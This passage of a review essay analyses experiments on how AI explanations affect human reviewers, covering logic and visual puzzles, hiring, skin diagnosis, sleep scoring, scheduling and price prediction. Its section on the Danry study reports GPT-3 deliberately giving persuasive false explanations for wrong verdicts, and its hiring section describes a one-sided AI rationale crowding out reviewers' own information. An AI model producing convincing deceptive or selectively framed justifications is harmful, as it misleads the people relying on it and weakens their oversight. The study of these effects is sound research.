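On the visual puzzles, people shown probabilities corrected 30 of 80 errors, and people shown written explanations corrected 13 of 80. But a test across all four AI displays narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). These two results are also the highest and lowest of the four, so the gap looks larger than it would in a comparison chosen beforehand.

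A bigger problem is that the two groups saw different errors. The answers with written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and those with probabilities came from DCNet, a specialised neural network. Cohen and colleagues chose a separate set of ten puzzles for each display so that every group would see six right answers and four wrong ones. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot, or its puzzles easier to solve. A better test would use the same answers for both displays.

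The overall accuracy figures for the visual puzzles are more reliable. People working alone got 24.6% right, and those with any kind of AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. None of the additions to the bare answer significantly improved accuracy.

On the logic questions, by contrast, ChatGPT-5's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points over its bare answers, and people beat the AI's own score of 60% only with this display. About 16 of the 24 points came from accepting more right answers and eight from correcting more errors. Explanations therefore improved both parts of appropriate reliance, whereas in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations helped only when the advice was right. People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

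The evidence on errors is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for both measures, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. Participants corrected 38 of 80 errors with ChatGPT-5's explanations and 22 of 80 with its answers alone. If every decision were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 5 to 35 percentage points. The real uncertainty is greater because each participant made four of those decisions.

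### Why prose helped with logic questions

In an earlier version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues propose that explanations work best when they take the same form as the task. A reader has to translate a sentence about rotating triangles into a mental picture, which uses up some of the attention needed for the puzzle. An LSAT question is already a verbal argument, so an explanation can break it into steps that the reader checks one by one. The idea is plausible and fits the more general account that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. However, the experiments did not measure mental effort, and other things changed along with the task.

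One difference was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the visual puzzles, while ChatGPT-5, a newer model, explained the logic questions. The content of the explanations may matter even more. For the logic questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options and showed participants its unedited text. A participant who doubted the AI's choice could presumably read what it had written about the alternatives. The Solve screeners saw only a defence of the verdict. If people corrected errors because they could compare the options, the result supports explanations that cover every option but is little evidence for prose explanations in general.

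The expert explanations came from an earlier study, in which researchers condensed a commercial LSAT guide and wrote their own explanations for the wrong options. People who saw these explanations scored 55.5%, against 48.5% with the answer alone and 72.5% with ChatGPT-5's text. Having competent reasons on the screen was evidently not enough to produce the score people reached with ChatGPT-5's text. That text received the highest ratings for clarity, so perhaps people found it easier to follow.

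A simpler explanation for the failure of probabilities on the logic questions is that they gave little indication of which answers to doubt. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to state how confident it was in each option, and it often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not it was correct. The probabilities for the visual puzzles were more informative. DCNet calculated a score for each option, and according to the earlier version, these scores tended to be higher when DCNet was right.

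Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if people had decided only the doubtful puzzles. Their rule accepted DCNet's answer whenever its top option led the next by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The gain came from accepting 95.0% of DCNet's right answers, since the rule corrected slightly fewer of its errors than the participants had (31.2% against 37.5%). No participants worked under this rule, and people who receive only the hard cases might behave differently.

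The revision changed the paper's argument more than its data. The earlier version centred on a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving their decisions. It stated that written explanations did worse than probabilities on the visual puzzles, and it presented the rule for doubtful cases as a promising direction. The revision gives the same figures for the logic questions, but describes the differences on the visual puzzles as statistically insignificant and treats the rule as a theoretical benchmark. It concludes that the right display depends on the task.

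The revised claim is more cautious and fits the numbers better, since a general paradox is hard to reconcile with a 24-point gain on logic questions. But the two tasks also differed in model and explanation format, so comparing them cannot establish which tasks suit prose explanations.

### When the reviewer knows something the AI does not

In the puzzle experiments, the person and the AI had the same information, but reviewers in real organisations often have more information than the system. For example, a hiring manager may have spoken to a candidate's former employer, while the AI had only the application form.

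This additional knowledge is one of the main reasons for having a reviewer. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) argues that if people have information the model lacks, the two together can potentially do better than either alone. If the reviewer has nothing to add, a more accurate AI would often do better without them.

A preregistered hiring experiment tested how reading an AI's reasoning affects people's use of information the AI lacks. Its 752 participants, about 61% of whom had some hiring experience, played hiring managers and earned bonuses for their performance. They received recommendations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and also had information that the model did not. One group saw only the recommendation, another saw a single paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw a longer text with three reasons. The researchers added a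 delay for the first group so that it waited about as long as the group that received the short text.

Both the short and the long reasoning made participants trust the AI more, agree with it more often, and make less use of information only they had. The researchers call this crowding out, because the AI's reasons replaced the participants' own information in the decision when the two should have been combined.

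The recommendations were based on very little data. In one example from the experiment, Gemini received the education and experience scores of ten past candidates, with the decision on each, and recommended rejecting a new candidate who scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. The short explanation, which sounds decisive, was that the company had rejected a candidate with the same experience score and a much better education score of 4.

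The short explanation cited one precedent that looked consistent and left out the cases among the ten that conflicted with it. The company had also hired someone with an education score of 4 and even less experience. Two past candidates had identical scores, and it had hired one and rejected the other. Education and experience alone could not account for those decisions, so a careful manager would have had good reason to look for other information.

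Participants also did not read Gemini's unedited reasoning. For the long version, the researchers had a language model rewrite it as three reasons supporting the final decision, in the voice of someone thinking the problem through. The full reasoning might have contained more hesitation, which might have prompted people to use their own knowledge. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a confident, one-sided summary that looks like live reasoning. The result is still relevant to the many commercial products that also show users a tidied summary.

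Crowding out is especially worrying for oversight because checking the explanation does not reveal the problem. Suppose an AI recommends hiring a nurse because of her degree and ten years of experience, and the manager has just learned that her licence has lapsed. The explanation is true, and it may correctly describe how the AI reached its recommendation. The manager can verify all of it and still wrongly hire her, because it does not mention the licence. The manager may be the only person in the process who knows about the lapse, so a later check is unlikely to catch the mistake.

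The explanation also gives the manager less new evidence than it appears to, because the AI's recommendation already reflects the candidate's degree and experience. Reading those reasons should change the manager's mind only if they reveal something about the recommendation's quality, such as a misread date or a consideration the manager had overlooked.

A practical remedy would be to ask reviewers what they know about the case before they see the AI's reasons, or to list the information the AI did not have. A note that the system has not checked professional licences would point the manager to the relevant fact. The hiring experiment compared only different amounts of reasoning, so it did not test such a note.

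### Explanations for deliberately wrong verdicts

An AI system that justifies a wrong answer has to make it sound reasonable. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how far this can mislead people. Its 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), then received feedback from an AI and could revise the rating. Roughly half of the participants rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

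Wrong labels without explanations increased belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and reduced belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding explanations increased belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and reduced belief in true ones by another 0.72 points. The label alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases. In the Solve experiment, too, most of the influence came from the verdict.

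Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and suggest that novelty or emotional content might be responsible. A simpler possibility is that someone who already believes a true headline can't believe it much more strongly after an honest explanation confirms it, whereas a deceptive explanation can weaken that belief considerably. Comparing labels with and without explanations avoids this problem because both groups received the same wrong verdicts.

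People did notice some bad arguments. The researchers classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was correct. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive-health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 argued that the headline was true because the organisation had announced a bus tour for a campaign with another name. Even if that tour was real, it would not show that the headline was true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines, the difference was similar in size but not statistically significant.

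This suggests that reviewers can catch some errors just by reading closely. A valid argument from a false premise is harder to catch, because the reader needs outside evidence to reject it. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after reading a deceptive explanation, although people's ratings of their own knowledge may reflect their confidence more than what they know.

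The materials contain at least one mistake. The published examples treat the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The effects described above come from headlines, so this example does not undermine them, but it shows that even researchers can accept a wrong answer that comes with a plausible explanation.

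A bank or hospital would not normally instruct its AI to deceive staff, but GPT-3 produced these explanations much as a model would after an unintended mistake. The researchers gave it a wrong verdict and asked it to complete the sentence with a reason. In the income experiment, GPT-4o also had to state its prediction before explaining it, so when the prediction was wrong, the explanation justified an error. Danry and colleagues generated several explanations for each headline and kept the best ones, which probably made them more convincing than GPT-3's average output. Today's models write far better than GPT-3 and may be as convincing without this selection.

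People can also mistake an orderly procedure for a correct result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checked the work of AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Six participants accepted a wrong outcome because the recorded steps leading to it seemed reasonable. They seem to have considered only whether the steps made sense. The same kind of record helped another participant, who compared it with the task and noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, as the task required.

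### From paid volunteers to working reviewers

These experiments are good at isolating the effect of an explanation because they use random assignment and questions with known answers. They are less good at predicting the size of that effect in real workplaces, partly because the AI in them is wrong so often. Its error rate was roughly 25–33% in the income and school tasks, 40% in the ten-question puzzle experiments and about 50% in the headline experiment. Researchers need many errors to measure how many of them people catch, but few organisations would keep using a system with such high error rates.

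The logic questions show how much the AI's error rate matters. Participants with ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted 89.2% of right answers and corrected 47.5% of wrong ones. If reviewers kept to those rates whatever the AI's accuracy, they would beat an AI that is right 60% of the time by 12.5 points. The advantage would disappear once the AI was right about 81% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would score only 87%. Real reviewers would probably learn to defer more to such an AI, but they might then miss more of its rare mistakes.

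The experiments also control how people read. Marusich and colleagues made each explanation appear word by word and withheld the response buttons until it was complete, to discourage people from skipping it. They also told participants after every decision whether they had been right. At work, an employee with a full queue can ignore the explanation, and a loan officer may wait years to learn whether an approval was a mistake, or never find out. The experiments may therefore overstate how much explanations influence people who would normally skim them, and how quickly people learn when not to trust the AI.

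Expertise could change the results in either direction. A professional can check an explanation against a full file and years of similar cases, while someone guessing a stranger's income from a row of census data has almost nothing to check it against. But the professional also has more private knowledge, which a confident explanation could lead them to neglect.

Volunteers also face few consequences for a wrong decision, although some of these experiments encouraged concentration by paying bonuses for correct ones. An employee who overrides the AI may have to justify that choice to a manager, while one who follows it can point to the written explanation if something goes wrong. Explanations could therefore influence decisions more at work than in the laboratory, even among reviewers who do not find them convincing.

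## Experiments with clinicians and other professionals

In the MIT Solve experiment, expertise did not seem to protect against a persuasive but wrong rationale, although it should offer some protection. But the experts there did not necessarily know much about health.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment with 623 members of the public and another that tested 153 primary care physicians on medical cases. It is the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Its main results match those in a press account of the journal version, DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

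### The public and photographs of moles

Lay participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image classifier made a prediction for every photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right on ten of the 12. Participants saw one of four displays. The simplest gave the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it. Each of the other three also included either a heat map of the areas that most influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. GPT-4V only supplied reasons for the classifier's diagnosis.

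The researchers randomly assigned people either to answer before seeing the AI's prediction or to see the prediction first. Only the people who answered before seeing it gave an unaided answer to compare with a later one, so the changes below must come from that group, about 78 people per display.

| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
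| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

All these figures are in percentage points. Each display that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, and the loss was always about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. Explanations apparently made people follow the AI more without making them better at judging when to follow it. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants, wrong predictions reduced people's performance by 4.8 points more with a written explanation than without one. The 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 9.3 points, so the size of this extra harm is very uncertain.

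In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the study, as saying that the model's errors hurt people more than its correct predictions helped them. This is true per image, but it doesn't mean that people followed wrong advice more readily. They were right about 70% of the time on their own, so they had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If they started out equally accurate on the images the AI got right and the images it got wrong, written explanations led them to give up about 44% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and about 30% of their right answers when it was wrong. With the bare prediction, the shares were 28% and 21%.

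Written explanations still gave the highest overall accuracy, because this AI was right five times out of six, but Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the displays. On these figures, written explanations would lead to more accurate decisions than the bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

With the AI's help, the public's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% across all displays, but accepting every prediction would have given 83.3%. Most of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Since the photographs were split evenly between harmless moles and melanomas, this implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas. Missing a melanoma is the more serious mistake because it may delay cancer treatment, while wrongly suspecting a harmless mole leads to an unnecessary appointment.

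The explanations seldom contained invented details. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma. A participant could see in the photograph that the mole was uneven, but lacked the experience to know that harmless moles can be uneven too. An explanation that can be checked against the photograph can therefore still mislead someone who cannot judge how strong the evidence is.

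### Doctors with few right answers to lose

The physicians had a much harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed their three most likely diagnoses for each, with no list of options beyond an auto-complete function covering 445 diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points (95% interval 16.8 to 34.9) and the written explanation by 17.7 points. The interval for the 8.1-point difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of the explanation. Zewe writes that clinicians "performed best" with the prediction alone. This is true of the averages, but the experiment was too small to establish that explanations made physicians less accurate than the bare prediction did.

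When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy did not fall with any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training and resisted the errors. The lead author similarly says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the study, that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced people the explanation itself becomes part of the evidence.

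That may be true, but the physicians' accuracy was already so low that it could hardly fall. A doctor who would have given the wrong diagnosis anyway is no less accurate after copying a different wrong diagnosis from the AI. About 19 physicians per display answered before seeing the AI, and each saw two or three wrong predictions. If they were right 11.5% of the time on those images, each group gave only five or six right answers that a misleading explanation could have changed. Over-reliance could therefore have been common without noticeably lowering accuracy. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a much better test.

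The physicians also often did not follow good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right in about a third of cases, although the AI was right in nearly four-fifths. A rough calculation suggests that when the AI was right, they listed its diagnosis first only about 40% of the time. Their three diagnoses included the right one in about 60% of cases, so they often seem to have listed it second or third. Reviewers who follow so little advice will also avoid some bad advice, even if they are no better at recognising it.

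The clearest benefit of written explanations was that more confident physicians also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), whereas without AI, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (0.08). This is useful in a clinic because a doctor who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can order a test or ask a specialist. But the comparison is with no AI at all, so it does not show how much the explanations added to the prediction alone. The published p-value also implies that only about 26 physicians contributed to the higher correlation, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.74.

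Xu and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing from a single photograph differs greatly from normal practice. The physicians could not examine the patient, ask how long a rash had been there or learn the patient's age. In a clinic, this information could help a doctor catch an AI's mistake. Doctors might also fail to use it, as happened with some of the participants' own information in the hiring experiment.

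### Students, physicians and dermatologists

The public and the physicians did different tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if every image they got right was one the AI had also got right. The deferential share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). This is the study's best evidence that clinical experience protects against deference to the AI, and it is fairly weak.

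The measure also makes people with less knowledge look more deferential, however they respond to advice. Someone who ignores the AI completely still counts as deferential if they cannot diagnose the two or three images it got wrong. The same problem affects the finding, prominent in Zewe's article, that the most deferential people were the least accurate on their own. Among the public, deferential participants started at 65.8% accuracy and the others at 72.5%, but participants avoided being classed as deferential by getting images right when the AI was wrong, which is partly a sign of skill.

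Any protection the physicians had also seemed to depend on forming their own answer first. When they saw the AI's prediction and a written explanation before giving any answer, the proportion who were deferential rose by 19 percentage points, the largest increase for any display. With around 19 physicians in each group, that is a difference of about four people. Even so, the result suggests caution about treating expertise as a fixed property of the reviewer.

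In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study, 76 dermatologists distinguished melanomas from harmless moles more accurately when the AI's predictions came with explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless moles they cleared, was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations added (p = 0.013). Adding explanations improved accuracy for 34 dermatologists, reduced it for 20 and made no difference for 22.

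The content of the explanations may account for some of this. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describes a system whose explanations closely matched dermatologists' own. Such explanations point specialists to features they already know how to weigh. They also increased the specialists' confidence and trust, which would be a disadvantage when the AI was wrong. The 2.8-point average gain could have come from dermatologists catching more of the AI's errors or just accepting more of its correct predictions.

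### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Clinicians' unaided accuracy was much higher in an older experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge from written vignettes and chest X-rays whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. On their own, they were right 73.0% of the time.

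Some of the AI's predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from versions the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased version gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the prediction. If explanations expose bad reasoning, a heat map that highlights an irrelevant part of the image should make a doctor doubt the prediction.

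The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points in favour of heat maps has a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, which is consistent with a modest benefit but rules out anything close to a full recovery of the lost accuracy. The accurate model improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points with predictions alone and by 4.4 points with heat maps.

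These clinicians were well trained and mostly right without help, yet a bad model misled them. The contrast with the skin study supports the simpler explanation for the physicians' apparent resilience, which is that they had very few right answers to lose. The results could also differ partly because the 2023 model's errors followed a consistent pattern and its explanations were images, which may be harder to interpret than prose. Neither study shows how the hospital clinicians would have responded to a paragraph defending the biased diagnosis.

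Later work has not settled whether training helps. Xu and colleagues note that their result differs from earlier findings that medical experts outside dermatology followed incorrect AI. They also compare it with an earlier skin study by Groh and colleagues, in which primary care physicians used an AI that was either 84% or 47% accurate. The gap between the physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin narrowed with the better system and widened with the weaker one. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians may adopt more of a weak system's errors in difficult cases. If so, physicians are probably not immune to bad advice in general.

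### Sleep scorers and a transparent AI

Sleep laboratories record brain waves, breathing and pulse overnight, and trained scorers mark each arousal, a brief disruption of sleep that helps doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Experts often disagree on this task, whereas medical images tend to have an agreed diagnosis. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested eight professional scorers, each with at least four years of experience in sleep diagnostics, on real recordings from a German clinic.

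The black-box version of the AI only highlighted suspected arousals. The transparent version also showed the AI's confidence, the threshold for marking an arousal and the signals that had most influenced it. These explanations were feature-based and contained no prose. In two conditions, scorers had the AI's suggestions from the start. In the other two, they first marked the recording by hand and then revised their work with the AI's help.

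Kraft and colleagues measured performance with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real arousals that a scorer found with the share of the scorer's marks that were correct. The scorers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, so it was difficult to decide what counted as correct. The researchers therefore used both a consensus built mainly from the participants' own unaided marks and the original marks made at the clinic, which came from the same source as the AI's training data.

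The AI did not improve the scorers' average score against the consensus, which was 0.57 both with and without it. Scorers found more real arousals after seeing the AI's suggestions, but they also accepted many false ones. The published counts for the eight participants work out to about 13 more correct marks and 34 more incorrect ones per scorer. Scorers deleted very few of their original marks. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. The consensus favours unaided work because each scorer's own marks helped to define it, but nearly three false additions for each true one is still a poor result for professionals doing their usual job.

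The average, measured against the clinic's marks, rose from 0.42 to 0.56, so the AI moved scorers towards the habits of the people whose work it had learned from. A laboratory that wants consistent scoring might value this, though it is different from catching mistakes.

According to the abstract, transparent assistance improved performance by about 30% over black-box assistance when scorers used it to revise their work. That figure comes from dividing the scorers' result by the AI's result on the same recording, as in the last column of this table. All scores use the clinic's marks as the standard.

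| Assistance | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, after manual scoring | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Transparent, after manual scoring | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Black box, from the start | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Transparent, from the start | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

In the revision conditions, the ratio rose by 30%, but the scorers' result rose from 0.52 to 0.59, or about 13%. Much of the improvement in the ratio came from the AI doing worse on the recording used with the transparent display. When assistance was available from the start, the scorers' result was lower with the transparent display (0.54 against 0.58), even though the ratio was higher. Kraft and colleagues caution that a high ratio mainly means that people stayed close to the AI's suggestions.

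Each condition also used a different patient's recording, which all eight scorers saw. The recording shown with the transparent display may have been easier to score, and no calculation can correct for that. Swapping the recordings between displays for half of the scorers would have dealt with this.

The transparent version took extra time to use, and so did revising a manual score. Most participants preferred to have the AI's help from the start, which was also faster. Participants overwhelmingly favoured the transparent version, and seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none. These opinions may be more favourable than those of the profession as a whole, because many scorers refused to take part, mainly for fear that AI would replace them.

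One scorer, who used the black-box version from the start, relied on the AI so heavily that they checked only the passages it had highlighted and skipped the rest of the recording. They would therefore not have caught any arousal that the AI had missed. Explanations attached to the highlighted passages could not have fixed this, because the missed arousals would have had no explanations.

### Where nurse planners looked

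The scorer who skipped most of a recording was easy to observe, but researchers usually have to infer from decisions whether people checked the evidence. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, measured this more directly by having 16 hospital employees wear eye-tracking glasses while they reviewed changes to a ward's shift plan. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, with long scheduling experience, and four were nurses.

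The system suggested changes such as giving a nurse a day off when it predicted too many staff. Participants accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without. Each explanation was a short phrase below the suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The system chose changes by calculating penalties for staffing problems and broken rules, and the phrase named the penalty that the change reduced most. The explanations were therefore true but incomplete, and far less persuasive than a paragraph from a language model.

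The explanations still changed where people looked. The median share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5% when explanations were present, while the share spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Both changes were statistically significant. The average time looking at the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but this varied so much between participants that the researchers do not treat the drop as reliable.

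Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. A planner who knows the purpose of a change may be able to go straight to the relevant shift, but may also look less carefully at the plan, which is the only place where a side effect would be visible. For example, a change might fix overstaffing on Tuesday but leave an inexperienced nurse alone on Wednesday night. The explanation about Tuesday would be accurate, and the planner would find the problem only by looking at the rest of the plan. The plan may also have received a smaller share of viewing time simply because people needed time to read the extra text.

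Participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions when they saw explanations and 4.44 when they did not, and their confidence was almost identical. With 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a suggestion. More importantly, the task had no right answers, so the acceptance rate does not show whether the choices got better or worse.

The eye-tracking method would be more informative if some suggestions had hidden faults. Researchers could then see whether planners who spent less time looking at the schedule also missed more faults, and whether scheduling experience made a difference. They could also repeat the test on a working ward, where planners schedule real colleagues and have to deal with the consequences of the rota.

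## Experiments with interpretable models and feature-based explanations

Before language models could write rationales, researchers tested whether people would catch more of an AI's mistakes if they could see how it worked. A loan officer, for example, could compare a model's formula, or the facts that counted most, with the applicant's file. The experiments found little evidence that this helped people catch mistakes, and many of their results later recurred in studies of written explanations.

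### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online workers estimated the sale prices of apartments, with help from a model. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. The simpler version of the model used only two of them:

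predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw these coefficients and the predicted price, and others saw only the price. Another version of the model used all eight facts, again with the coefficients shown or hidden. The "black box" was therefore a simple formula hidden from participants, so the comparison isolates the effect of showing people an interpretable model's calculation.

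To test whether people would notice a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model prices it at $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. The model therefore adds $700,000 for two bathrooms that a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs. Anyone who could see the coefficients had enough information to spot this mistake.

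In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. Following the predictions would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw either formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw no formula (p = 0.003). The second experiment scaled the prices down to typical American levels and found the same pattern.

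The prediction itself also misled people, whether or not they saw the formula. A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. Participants who worked without a model estimated the apartment's price more accurately than those who had one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why the formula made matters worse. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction first, and their guess stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. Those who knew the formula guessed the model's inflated prediction fairly accurately, so they had a high number in front of them. The others guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would adjust for the strange layout.

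The other possible reason was information overload, as the coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and the formula still made people less likely to correct the model on two odd apartments. Anchoring on their own guesses cannot be the whole explanation. Some participants also saw a warning to take into account the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and with it the formula had no statistically clear disadvantage for either apartment (p = 0.996 for one and p = 0.10 for the other).

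This fits the overload account, but the researchers did not measure what people paid attention to. The formula may also have made the price seem justified, since "$350,000 per bathroom" explains why a three-bathroom apartment would be expensive. A warning about the bathrooms would weaken that justification as well as draw attention to the layout. In a later eye-tracking experiment by Rollwagen and colleagues, nurse planners spent a smaller share of their time looking at the shift plan when explanations were present, which gives the overload account some support.

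In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments before they learned there was a model. Showing them the model's formula afterwards had no detectable effect on how well they corrected its mistakes. They had already studied each apartment, so they may have been more likely to remember any odd layout.

The participants were not property experts and received a flat fee regardless of accuracy. The evidence that seeing the formula did harm comes mainly from two invented apartments. For the real two-bathroom apartment, seeing it did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's price. An estate agent with money at stake might have noticed the problem with all three apartments.

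The formula was very useful to the researchers themselves, who could see that the model put a high price on every bathroom and so knew what kind of apartment it would misprice. This suggests that an interpretable model may be more useful to an auditor who studies it in advance than to a reviewer who sees it alongside each case.

### Accuracy, trust and the missing comparison with AI alone

Some early experiments found that explanations improved decisions. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people judged fat content correctly 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendation and 74% with an explanation as well. Only 19 people saw the recommendation without an explanation, but the researchers repeated the experiment and report the same main results.

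When the simulated AI in that experiment was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with the example plates but only 48% with the ingredient lists. Yet 63% of them preferred the lists, and their average trust was higher with them (3.68 against 3.44 out of five). Overall accuracy did not show this weakness of the lists, because participants did slightly better with them when the AI was right (81% against 78%).

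Preferences also depended on how the researchers collected them. When 11 people talked through their decisions aloud, eight preferred the example plates. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that speaking made participants think harder about the explanations.

The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so even with explanations, people did no better than if they had accepted every recommendation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem in other studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

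### When people and the AI are equally good

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and paid bonuses for accuracy. On the review tasks, they also paid an extra accuracy bonus that nobody could earn by copying the AI.

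The comparison group saw the AI's confidence as well as its recommendation, which made it a harder baseline for explanations to beat than the recommendation alone. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, or phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote one- or two-sentence explanations themselves, having found no automated method that could produce reasonable ones.

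People who had the AI's help were more accurate than both the AI and unaided people in every version of the experiment. On beer reviews, for example, they were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy in any of the three tasks.

Explaining only the recommended answer improved accuracy when the AI was right, but reduced it on beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues write that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation "regardless of its correctness". On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and they learned after each decision whether they had been right. The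 researchers suggest that participants who saw obvious mistakes came to rely on the AI less, however convincing its explanations were.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive display that highlighted the evidence for the AI's recommended answer and, when the AI was less confident, evidence for the alternative too. This made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy.

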